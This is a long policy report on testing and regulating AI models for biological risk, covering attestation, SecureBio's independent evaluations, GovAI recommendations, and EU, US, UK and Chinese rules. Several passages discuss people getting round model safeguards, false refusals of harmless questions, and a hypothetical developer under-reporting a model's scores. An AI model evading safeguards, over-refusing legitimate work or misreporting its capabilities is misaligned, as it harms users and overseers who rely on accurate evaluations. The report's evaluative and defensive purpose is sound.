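Under STREAM, a company can withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides an attestation for the model report.

The statement's wording determines how much it proves. A statement that the institute received the threat model confirms little more than that a document exists. A statement that the institute read every question, ran the test on the released version and agreed with the company's conclusion would be far more informative. A useful statement would also include how long the reviewers spent and what they could not see.

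Outsiders can check whether a margin of error fits the number of questions, and they can rerun public benchmarks on the released model. If the weights are public, as Beam's are, they can repeat almost any test for which they have the questions. But they can't check a score on private questions, or a result from an unreleased version without safeguards.

*Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic commitments, which can show that a company chose its criteria in advance without revealing them at the time. Before testing begins, the company runs its document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes the code. When the company later releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, since changing a single word would produce a different code. The document should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could discover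 a simple threshold by trying every number from 1 to 100.

A matching code proves only that the document existed when the company published the code. A company could publish codes for ten different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient one, unless it had to register a single code with an outside body. If the document is too sensitive to release, the public still needs someone with access to confirm its contents.

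### Access, money and the right to publish

An attesting body might only review what a company did, whereas an independent evaluator runs its own tests. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can confirm a company's results, add an independent method and supply expertise. Rerunning a company's test can catch mistakes in how its staff ran or reported it, but only a different test is likely to show that they chose the wrong one.

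Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 model reports and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside groups appear in many of the reports, and some get funding from developers whose models they help evaluate.

Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, have written a standard called AEF-1 to protect the independence of such testing. SecureBio, which helped write it, has published how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It then discloses which versions it received and how long it had access, and says publicly if the access was inadequate. Its published principles set no minimum length of access.

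SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of testing and does other assessments unpaid. It discloses whether each assessment was paid for and refuses funding that depends on the results. This prevents a company from paying for a particular answer, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to criticise. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled industry fund and cites TÜV, Germany's technical inspection bodies, as a model for trusted outside institutions. A fund would make evaluators less likely to lose a client over a harsh finding, provided the companies paying into it didn't also choose the evaluators.

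Under SecureBio's rules, a developer can read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but it can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so readers aren't limited to extracts the developer has chosen.

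Evaluators may disclose these arrangements in different places, or not at all. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a common template for them, covering the evaluator's organisation and incentives, its level of access, and the computing power, time and money available. STREAM has no separate criterion for conflicts of interest, so the two formats would complement each other.

### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

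SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how independent testing can fit into a release schedule. It found a weakness in one layer of safeguards, and OpenAI then changed that layer. SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026, sent OpenAI its first findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

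SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, but had the updated versions for only the last seven. Its report on GPT-5.5 shows that it had about a week with that model in April. Either period is long enough to run automated tests and have specialists question the model.

Reporting early findings made the schedule workable, because the final report came only four days before the release.

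SecureBio also had broad access. It tested the same underlying model with different combinations of safeguards, including a version with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

The public had less information. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, 15 days after the release. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't switch off some of its safeguards to repeat the comparison, so they must rely on SecureBio and OpenAI for evidence that the repair worked. SecureBio's full report reviews the assessment against AEF-1, but SecureBio did the assessment itself and helped write the standard, so a check by another organisation would be more convincing.

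OpenAI might have found the weakness on its own, and this is only one case. Still, a finding that leads a company to change its product before release is better evidence that outside testing is useful than a finding that confirms what the company already believed.

### Making safeguard results comparable

The STREAM standard is for capability benchmarks, so a company could follow it in full and still publish very little about how well its safeguards work. In June 2026, GovAI proposed a complementary approach, with seven recommendations for reporting on safeguards against biological misuse.

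GovAI wants companies to use shared benchmarks and publish results for each category of biological risk, because an average can hide a weak category. For example, if a benchmark had ten equally large categories, a model could refuse 90% of dangerous requests overall while answering every request in one category. GovAI also wants companies to report how easily testers got round the safeguards and how the model performed when they did.

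A good report would give both the rate at which a model blocks dangerous scientific questions and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones, known as false refusals. SecureBio did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66% of high-risk prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, so reporting only one figure would hide either GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness at blocking dangerous questions or its strength at answering safe ones.

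The rate at which a model wrongly refuses harmless questions also depends on which questions are in the test, so companies should report it by field as well as overall. Suppose a model wrongly refuses ten of 1,000 harmless questions, an overall rate of 1%. If 950 of the questions are about ordinary biology and all ten refusals are among the 50 about virology, the rate for virology is 20%.

GovAI calls for a separate finding on each major form of deployment, which guards against another misleading average. A model might block 98% of dangerous requests in its own app, 90% through a connection for outside software and 60% on a partner's platform. If the three channels carry 90%, 9% and 1% of such requests, the average is about 97%. But a malicious user can choose the partner's platform, where the safeguards miss 40%.

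GovAI also wants companies to explain how their safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful within a capability tier. A model that raises novices' success by half and one that triples it might both be in the same tier, and a company could otherwise apply the same safeguards to both. When someone finds a new weakness, the company should report how it reassessed and updated its safeguards.

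The last two recommendations concern scientists who need answers that the public version of a model refuses to give. GovAI proposes giving vetted researchers access to a less restricted model, with additional oversight to compensate. A report on such a deployment would have to cover the vetting and oversight as well as the model's refusals.

Current tests focus on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine evidence about all of these to show whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easy to compare, but it could hide a weak layer. Combined protection also depends on whether the layers miss the same requests. If a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss 10% of dangerous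 requests, only 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. A company that publishes a level should also publish the results for each layer and say whether anyone has tested the layers together.

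## What do laws and governments already require?

The reporting standards described above are voluntary, but some governments now require testing. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers that don't. California requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither specifies which biological tests developers should run or what score is too high.

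### The duty to test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means models advanced enough to cause widespread harm in the EU. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 55* requires developers of these models to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage, adds that the evaluations are needed particularly before a model first goes on the market.

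Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but developers have no agreed protocol to follow in biology. They must still test, though they can choose how to show that they comply. They can follow an approved code of practice, which is voluntary, or a European standard that covers the duty, or they can satisfy the European Commission, the EU's executive, that another method is adequate.

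Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code must assess every model it covers for four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. This risk includes accidents as well as attacks. It also includes making harm either easier to cause or more severe, so signatories should consider skilled users as well as novices.

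The Code leaves thresholds to the companies. Each signatory divides a risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, after allowing a margin for abilities that its tests missed and for later improvements. Two companies could both comply even if one restricted a model that the other would have released to everyone.

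The Code is stricter about the quality of tests. Evaluators must try at least as hard to elicit a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a shorter test isn't automatically a breach. SecureBio had only 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that current release schedules are too tight.

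Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless they have searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To meet that second condition, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks. The second exception avoids repeating expensive tests on a minor update, but a much more capable model could get the same score on a saturated test. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should rule out such a test, but the company chooses which ones to use.

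### Who sees the results

The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, receives far more information than the public does. A signatory must give it a report containing all the relevant test results, an explanation of how it elicited and scored them, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The signatory may remove only what national security law requires it to remove. It must also describe the conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold, which addresses one of the main complaints about public model reports.

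Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

The full report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. A company that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The Office might then receive the detailed biology results three weeks after release, too late to stop people from downloading an open model.

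Signatories must update the report after a serious incident or a near miss, and at least every six months for their most capable models unless little has changed. If a model contributed to someone's death, the signatory must tell the Office within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named biological incidents among the large-scale harms that developers must address. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

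The Office can also test a model itself under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, either when a company's information is insufficient to judge whether it complies or to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, and as much access as the company's own staff have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company doesn't learn which questions the evaluators asked.

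In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs evidence of a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the company has broken the Act. A worrying biology score might help show the risk but would not be enough to support a finding that the company broke the Act.

The Office lacks the resources to use these powers fully. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 staff for the Office's AI safety unit.

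The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. Companies may not be able to avoid such questions by keeping a model in-house, because the Act may cover models that are never released to the public, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

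The Commission has also paid for its own tests. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it had joined a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor how AI could widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare models with human experts. The AI Office could then test every company's model with the same questions under the same conditions, which no company can do in its own report.

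The consortium draws on a small pool of specialists. One member, SecureBio, also tests models for developers, sometimes for payment, and another, GovAI, publishes recommendations on how the Office should regulate. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it has to consider any contracts they had with its developer, or with other developers, over at least the previous 12 months. Applying this rule strictly might exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

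### Why regulators still can't compare results

In October 2026, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers still had considerable discretion over how they evaluated biological risks and reported them to the AI Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats differed, so their results were hard to compare.

GovAI identified two other problems. Evaluations mostly covered the version of a model offered to ordinary customers, and less consistently covered other arrangements, such as programmes that give trusted users more access. The Office also knew little about what companies did when a worrying biological finding emerged, before or after release.

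The report makes nine recommendations, with five priorities. Companies should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access programmes
- set up processes for monitoring released models, escalating concerns and reporting incidents
- report how well their safeguards work, including against people trying to defeat them
- link each capability threshold to a named response
- report biological uplift in a standard format

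Trusted access belongs on the list because companies increasingly rely on it, and testing the public version of a model can't show how well they vet the users who get trusted access.

A standard format would solve only part of the problem of comparing results. Suppose one company reports that its model raised novices' success from 10% to 20%, and another reports a rise from 40% to 60%. With a shared format, readers could see that the first rate doubled, the second rose by half, and the control groups started from different levels. But if the first company used a hard task and the second an easy one, readers couldn't tell which model helps more. Researchers would need to test both models on the same task or have evidence of how the two tasks relate.

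Some of the recommendations need new guidance from the Office or a revised Code. But companies could adopt several of them now, because the Code already requires them to monitor released models, test their safeguards and describe what they will do at each tier.

### Are biological AI models covered?

The Code lists biological harm among its main risks, yet the Act may not cover most models trained on biological data. Legal specialists have debated this using the example of ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. Anyone can download a version of the smallest model, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's interface, which has safety filters.

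Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't specify whether tasks within one science are enough. The Commission's guidelines therefore suggest a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so it doesn't meet the output condition.

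Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) wanted the Act to cover ESM3 but concluded in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it doesn't meaningfully do so at present. The guidelines focus on language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. They also list models of physical systems among those outside the definition.

Other parts of the law, however, suggest that biological models such as ESM3 could count as general. One recital suggests treating models with at least a billion parameters as general if developers trained them on enough data in a suitable way, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. An annex on identifying systemic risk mentions biological sequences. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

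*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes two ways to cover biological AI models without changing the Act. The Commission could treat protein and DNA sequences as a kind of language, since its guidelines never specify human language. Or it could use the guidelines' exception for models that fail the usual test but are still general enough to qualify. The first approach is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' reasons for choosing language. The second is more promising, because ESM3 can generate protein sequences and predict their structures and functions.

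Neither reading would by itself require anyone to test ESM3 for biological risk. ESM3 would be an ordinary general-purpose model, and its developer would mainly have to keep documents and share information. Training ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the law presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to separately designate it as a systemic-risk model because of its capabilities.

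The two analyses also disagree about which version used that much computing power. Qureshi and colleagues say it was the smallest, and Hopkins says it was the largest. The usual approximation supports Hopkins. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, so one pass through 771 billion units of data would take about 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹), or 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Reaching 10²³ would take about 15 passes. This version, which anyone can download, would therefore probably fall below the guidelines' computing threshold even if the Commission treated proteins as a language.

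Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 directly, or revise its guidelines to cover models that do many tasks within one field. Lawmakers could amend the Act so that a model can have systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as export controls, though these would do little about misuse inside the EU. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would combine it with new guidelines. Hopkins prefers general guidance to case-by-case decisions, which would miss any model that nobody brought to the Office's attention.

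An amendment would take longest but would fit the problem best, since a specialised model can be dangerous because it is good at one thing. Even an amended Act would miss some university models, because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption protects useful research, but it was easier to justify when research models were less capable.

### State laws in the United States

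No US federal law requires AI developers to test their models for biological risk. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had made some of them report to the government, so the binding rules now come from states.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they assess models against those thresholds and how they use outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

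SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One route it lists is expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a developer can't simply reuse its own definition. SB 53's biological route concerns weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a careless user's accident, which the EU's Code does.

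The definition also settles part of the argument about baselines. Developers may disregard information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model of this general kind. A company therefore can't disregard its model's help with a weapon just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A developer with undemanding thresholds can comply by publishing them and keeping to them. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, but the law doesn't prevent it from doing so. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties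 of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with the governor, they replaced that version with rules close to California's, including the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger.

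### Federal testing and the proposals to require it

The federal government tests AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which concentrates on national security risks, including biological ones. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and it can't require a company to submit a model or to act on the results. SecureBio won a contract to develop biological evaluations for CAISI before it won the European one, so the two governments may end up using related tests.

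Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that Congress make much of this compulsory. Developers of frontier models would have to assess the models' risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators inside their companies. The government would be able to block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

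Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. The worry is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that might be too expensive for a smaller rival, and it might press for tests that its own models already pass. But a compulsory wait would hurt the leading developers most, and Congress could limit large companies' advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and having officials choose the tests.

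### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's AI Security Institute has no testing law to enforce. It tests models by agreement with their developers and publishes some of its findings. This lets evaluators begin before release without a legal dispute, but a company can refuse access or ignore the results. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code cited the Institute as a good example of how to recruit, because it had hired technical specialists from leading AI companies.

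China has binding rules on testing, but they mainly concern the content a model generates. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to carry out a security assessment if their public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to test such services. Providers assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

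The standard resembles BioTIER in design, since it measures both failures to refuse and excessive refusals. But its 31 listed risks are mostly about illegal or discriminatory content, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. They don't include a test of whether a model gives novices or experts new biological abilities. The standard is formally a recommendation, though providers have good reason to follow it when they seek official approval.

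A national standards committee issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework treats the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons as a serious risk and recommends controls on sensitive training data. But it is guidance, and it sets no biological benchmark or passing score.

### The same model under different rules

| Jurisdiction | Is testing compulsory? | What must it cover in biology? | Who sees the results? |
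|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Signatories to the Code must assess biological attacks and accidents, using their own tiers | The AI Office in detail, the public in summary |
| California | The largest developers must publish an assessment framework and follow it | Expert-level help with biological weapons, using their own thresholds | The public in summary; a state office for risks from internal use |
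| New York | Similar duties from January 2027 | The same definition as California | The public in summary; a state office for incidents |
| US federal government | No | CAISI and the developer agree on the tests | CAISI and the developer |
| United Kingdom | No | The Institute and the developer agree on the tests | The Institute and the developer, with some publication |
| China | Yes, for some public services | No specific test of biological capability | Regulators |

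A company that trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sold it in the EU would have to evaluate it for systemic risk. The company would have no duties under SB 53 if it released the same model in California, because the state's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. ESM3 and Evo 2 fall below both thresholds.

None of these governments has set a common biological test. A large developer could send the same Virology Capabilities Test score to EU regulators, publish it in California and discuss it with UK officials, but only because several companies happen to use that test. The EU could be the first to establish a common test if the AI Office runs the consortium's tests on every model it supervises and publishes enough about the results for others to adopt the tests.

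## Should there be international requirements, and are they within reach?

If the EU adopted a common biological test, other governments could copy it without signing an agreement. Pannu and colleagues go further and call for "international standards and requirements" for safe AI systems. A standard describes how to carry out a test, and a requirement obliges someone to do it. Governments could agree on standards years before they agree on requirements.

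### Why national rules might not be enough

Pandemics cross borders, so a country that helps to prevent one also protects everybody else. This gives each country too little reason to pay for prevention. Suppose a country would suffer 5% of the world's losses in a pandemic, and a safeguard would cost it $100 million but lower expected losses worldwide by $1 billion. The country would save only $50 million, so it would lose money by acting alone. If 20 such countries all adopt the safeguard, each pays $100 million and saves $1 billion, a net gain of $900 million. But a country that dropped out would pay nothing and still save $950 million from the other 19 countries' safeguards. A recommendation doesn't remove that temptation, which is a good argument for a binding rule.

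The argument for international requirements is much weaker for harm that doesn't spread. An attack with a toxin would mostly hurt the country where it happened, and that country already has a strong reason to regulate the models used there. An international requirement can therefore be narrower than a national law. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of talks between American, Chinese and other experts, covers only severe outcomes "that could have a global impact".

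Models also cross borders, but governments have more control over some than others. French President Macron argued in November 2026 that market access should depend on agreeing to shared safety principles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Both ideas could work for models that companies run on their own computers. The EU has a large enough market to impose such conditions alone, though Barbados probably doesn't.

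Neither condition would do much about a model with downloadable weights, especially if a university gives it away. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot* argues that the risks from open-source biological models could push rival states to cooperate because they belong to no single state. Open-source developers often work under pseudonyms but gather on central platforms, which may be the most practical place to apply a rule. A hosting company could ask for a test report before accepting a biological AI model in a sensitive category, though the developer could still post the files elsewhere.

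Strict developers and states may also fall behind lax ones. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But competitive pressure affects restrictions much more than tests, which can be quick. SecureBio assessed GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days. A developer with a three-month lead would keep most of it after three weeks of testing, but would lose all of it by waiting six months for better safeguards.

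Competition is therefore a poor reason not to test, though it does make it harder to act on a bad result. INHR suggests that governments consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily, provided they also weigh the benefits of AI. An international rule would help most when a test gives a worrying result, but countries also have the least basis for agreement at that point, because no common biological threshold exists.

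Shared tests would save money. METR estimates the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial at $1.9 million, so ten governments that each ran a similar trial would spend $19 million. They would also compete for the same few specialists. But if every government relied on one test and its questions leaked, none of them would have a reliable test. Governments would do better to share methods and results while keeping several private tests.

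Some of the work also has to be done locally. According to a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, so a safeguard evaluation in English may not reliably predict what a model refuses in other languages.

### The main objections

An international agreement could specify which capabilities developers must test for and when, without setting a pass mark. Nobody can yet say which biology score should stop a release, so a pass mark fixed by treaty now would probably be wrong and hard to amend. Critics can fairly say that the science is immature, but that is a weak reason to leave out the duty to test. A technical body could replace the tests as models become too capable for them to measure.

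Results would still be hard to compare for some time because, as NTI points out, good reporting can't show that two methods measure the same thing.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A government's best tests may draw on classified knowledge, and evaluators also keep many unclassified questions private. Pannu and colleagues suggest private, secure infrastructure for developers to share their evaluations with one another and with their governments. That could work within one country or among close allies, but American and Chinese officials are unlikely to trust the same system.

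Institutes could still learn something from each other without sharing questions. Two of them could each run their own secret test on the same ten downloadable models and compare the rankings. If the rankings largely agreed, each institute would have some reason to take the other's results seriously. If they didn't, at least one test would need work, though perhaps neither institute would know which.

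Governments would also struggle to check whether others were complying. Downloadable models are the easiest case because every country can test the same files, although by then nobody can recall the copies. Suppose a developer reports a score of 30% on a test with 300 questions, and a foreign institute gets 55% from the same weights. Chance could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 8 points, but not one of 25. The institute couldn't tell whether the developer had cheated or had merely failed to draw out the model's full abilities, but it would have good grounds to ask.

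A model is harder to check when the company that made it doesn't release the weights. If the company uses the model only internally, outsiders can't test it without the cooperation of the company or its government. This matters more as companies hold back their strongest models.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A duty to publish test results is easier to check than a pause, because outsiders can compare the report with the released model rather than having to establish that nobody is secretly training a model.

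Requirements could also place a heavy burden on open science. If testing each of the 1,196 recent models in Epoch AI's catalogue cost a hypothetical $50,000, the total would be about $60 million. If a quick review of the published descriptions cleared 95% of them, testing the other 60 would cost $3 million. A rule should therefore begin with a review, and somebody other than a small university group should pay for the tests. INHR recommends financial or other incentives for academic laboratories.

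Many of these scientists have already accepted the principle. According to Pannu and colleagues, more than 100 people, including many academic developers of biological AI models, signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release and to develop evaluation frameworks together. But they didn't define the dangerous capabilities they would look for, so two signatories could test for very different things and both keep the commitment.

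Poorer countries also object that a rule against releasing weights could hurt them more than it would hurt American laboratories, because downloadable models let their scientists work without paying a foreign company. They have also had little say in the rules. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

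But these countries have much to lose from a pandemic, and many of them waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. A requirement would be fairer to them if it came with free tests and money for local evaluators. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build countries' AI capacity. Participants at a November summit in Barbados suggested regional pools of computer processors, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

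Finally, the largest companies might write the rules to suit themselves, since they can afford to send staff to every standards meeting. Sacks raised the same objection to Amodei's plan for Congress. INHR wants governments to involve AI and biotechnology companies in their deliberations, which is sensible because these companies know the most about their models. But everyone who helps to draft the tests should disclose who pays them, and small developers would need a cheap way to comply.

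### Forms of agreement and their record

Governments can cooperate without a treaty. The options below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest:

| Form | What participants do | Precedent or example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and reporting | Describe tests in the same terms and disclose the same details | Annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Joint testing | Test the same model and compare results | Exercises by government AI institutes |
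| Technical standards | Follow an agreed procedure, usually by choice | ISO standards for laboratories and gene synthesis |
| Mutual recognition | Accept test results from another country | OECD rules on chemical safety data |
| Coordinated national controls | Apply the same restrictions through their own laws | The Australia Group |
| Treaty duties | Accept obligations under international law | The Biological Weapons Convention |

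The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) brings together national standards bodies, including those of the US and China. In 2019 it published ISO 35001, a standard for managing biological risks in laboratories, eleven years after the European agreement it built on. In 2024 it published ISO 20688-2, a standard on gene synthesis that includes biosecurity screening. Both standards are voluntary unless a law, funder or customer requires them, so a supplier of synthetic DNA may be able to ignore the gene synthesis standard and keep selling.

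ISO typically reviews its standards every five years, but models can saturate a biology test within a year. An ISO standard for AI evaluations should therefore cover the procedure, such as how to set up the model, count refusals and report the margin of error. Evaluators could then replace the questions without amending the standard.

Mutual recognition requires more trust. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules. National authorities inspect the laboratories, so regulators have good reason to rely on tests done abroad. AI evaluators have no comparable inspection system and haven't agreed on the methods that inspectors would check.

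The Australia Group shows that governments can coordinate national laws without a treaty. It formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with imported materials. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, agree on common lists of materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each member then controls exports of the listed items under its own laws. The group has lasted four decades, and some countries outside it use its lists.

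Two of its weaknesses would carry over to AI. China and Russia are not members, and some developing countries have long objected to a club of suppliers deciding what they may buy. Export controls also work best on goods that pass through customs, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can send them over the internet.

Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It defines the weapons it bans by their purpose instead of listing them, so it still applies after fifty years of advances in biology. It also requires members to enforce the ban at home, which gives governments a legal basis for their own controls.

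But the Convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of declarations and inspections until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. Proposals for international inspections of AI companies will probably face both objections.

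Members agreed to exchange annual reports on relevant laboratories and other activities, but many governments fail to send them. A reporting agreement on AI would need somebody to follow up on missing reports and help countries that lack the staff to write them.

### The NTI and Concordia AI working group

The most specific effort on biological tests comes from outside government. NTI and Concordia AI launched their working group in August 2026, with technical input from SecureBio. It brings together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, who had little technical contact before then. According to the NTI launch statement, the group will develop shared terms and a minimum baseline for reporting results.

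The group has four lines of work. The first is to decide which parts of the system and procedure evaluators must keep the same for results to be comparable, and which differences they must report. The second is to link the topics tested to published threat models, so that readers can see why a capability might matter. The third is to examine whether tests are valid and reliable, and how capability scores relate to the results of uplift studies. The fourth is to determine what further evidence a developer needs before using a finding to decide on safeguards or a release.

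Its planned products include a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a reporting template. Members will also say how they would respond to a single finding, real or hypothetical. If they disagree, the group will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, had different threats in mind or set different thresholds. This exercise could be the most useful of the four products because it would give an early indication of whether comparable test results will lead to similar decisions, as governments may hope.

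Members may discuss only lawfully public information. They can't share exact prompts, weaknesses in particular models, or biological protocols. These limits probably allow Chinese and American evaluators to meet at all, but they also exclude the private tests that developers often rely on. The group focuses on deliberate misuse, so its template may need additions before regulators can use it for accidents, which the EU's Code also covers.

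The group doesn't publish its membership list, and nobody may attribute remarks to a participant. This helps people speak candidly, but outsiders can't tell how many members work for AI developers. Regulators should ask for a list of the organisations involved before adopting the group's guidance.

The working group is part of the AIxBio Global Forum. Teran's *Risky Business* describes how two of the Forum's other working groups, on safeguards for biological design tools and on risk assessment, brought together more than 50 experts at their autumn meetings. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists people from institutions in India, Jordan and Singapore, as well as specialists on infectious disease in Africa. If the Forum's members reviewed the template before NTI published it, countries outside the four main jurisdictions could influence it while it was still easy to change.

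### What governments have agreed

The international network of government AI institutes has ten members, but China isn't one of them. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, members tested a downloadable model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results. The network lets governments share expertise and agree on good practice, but it can't require developers to submit models or governments to act on the results.

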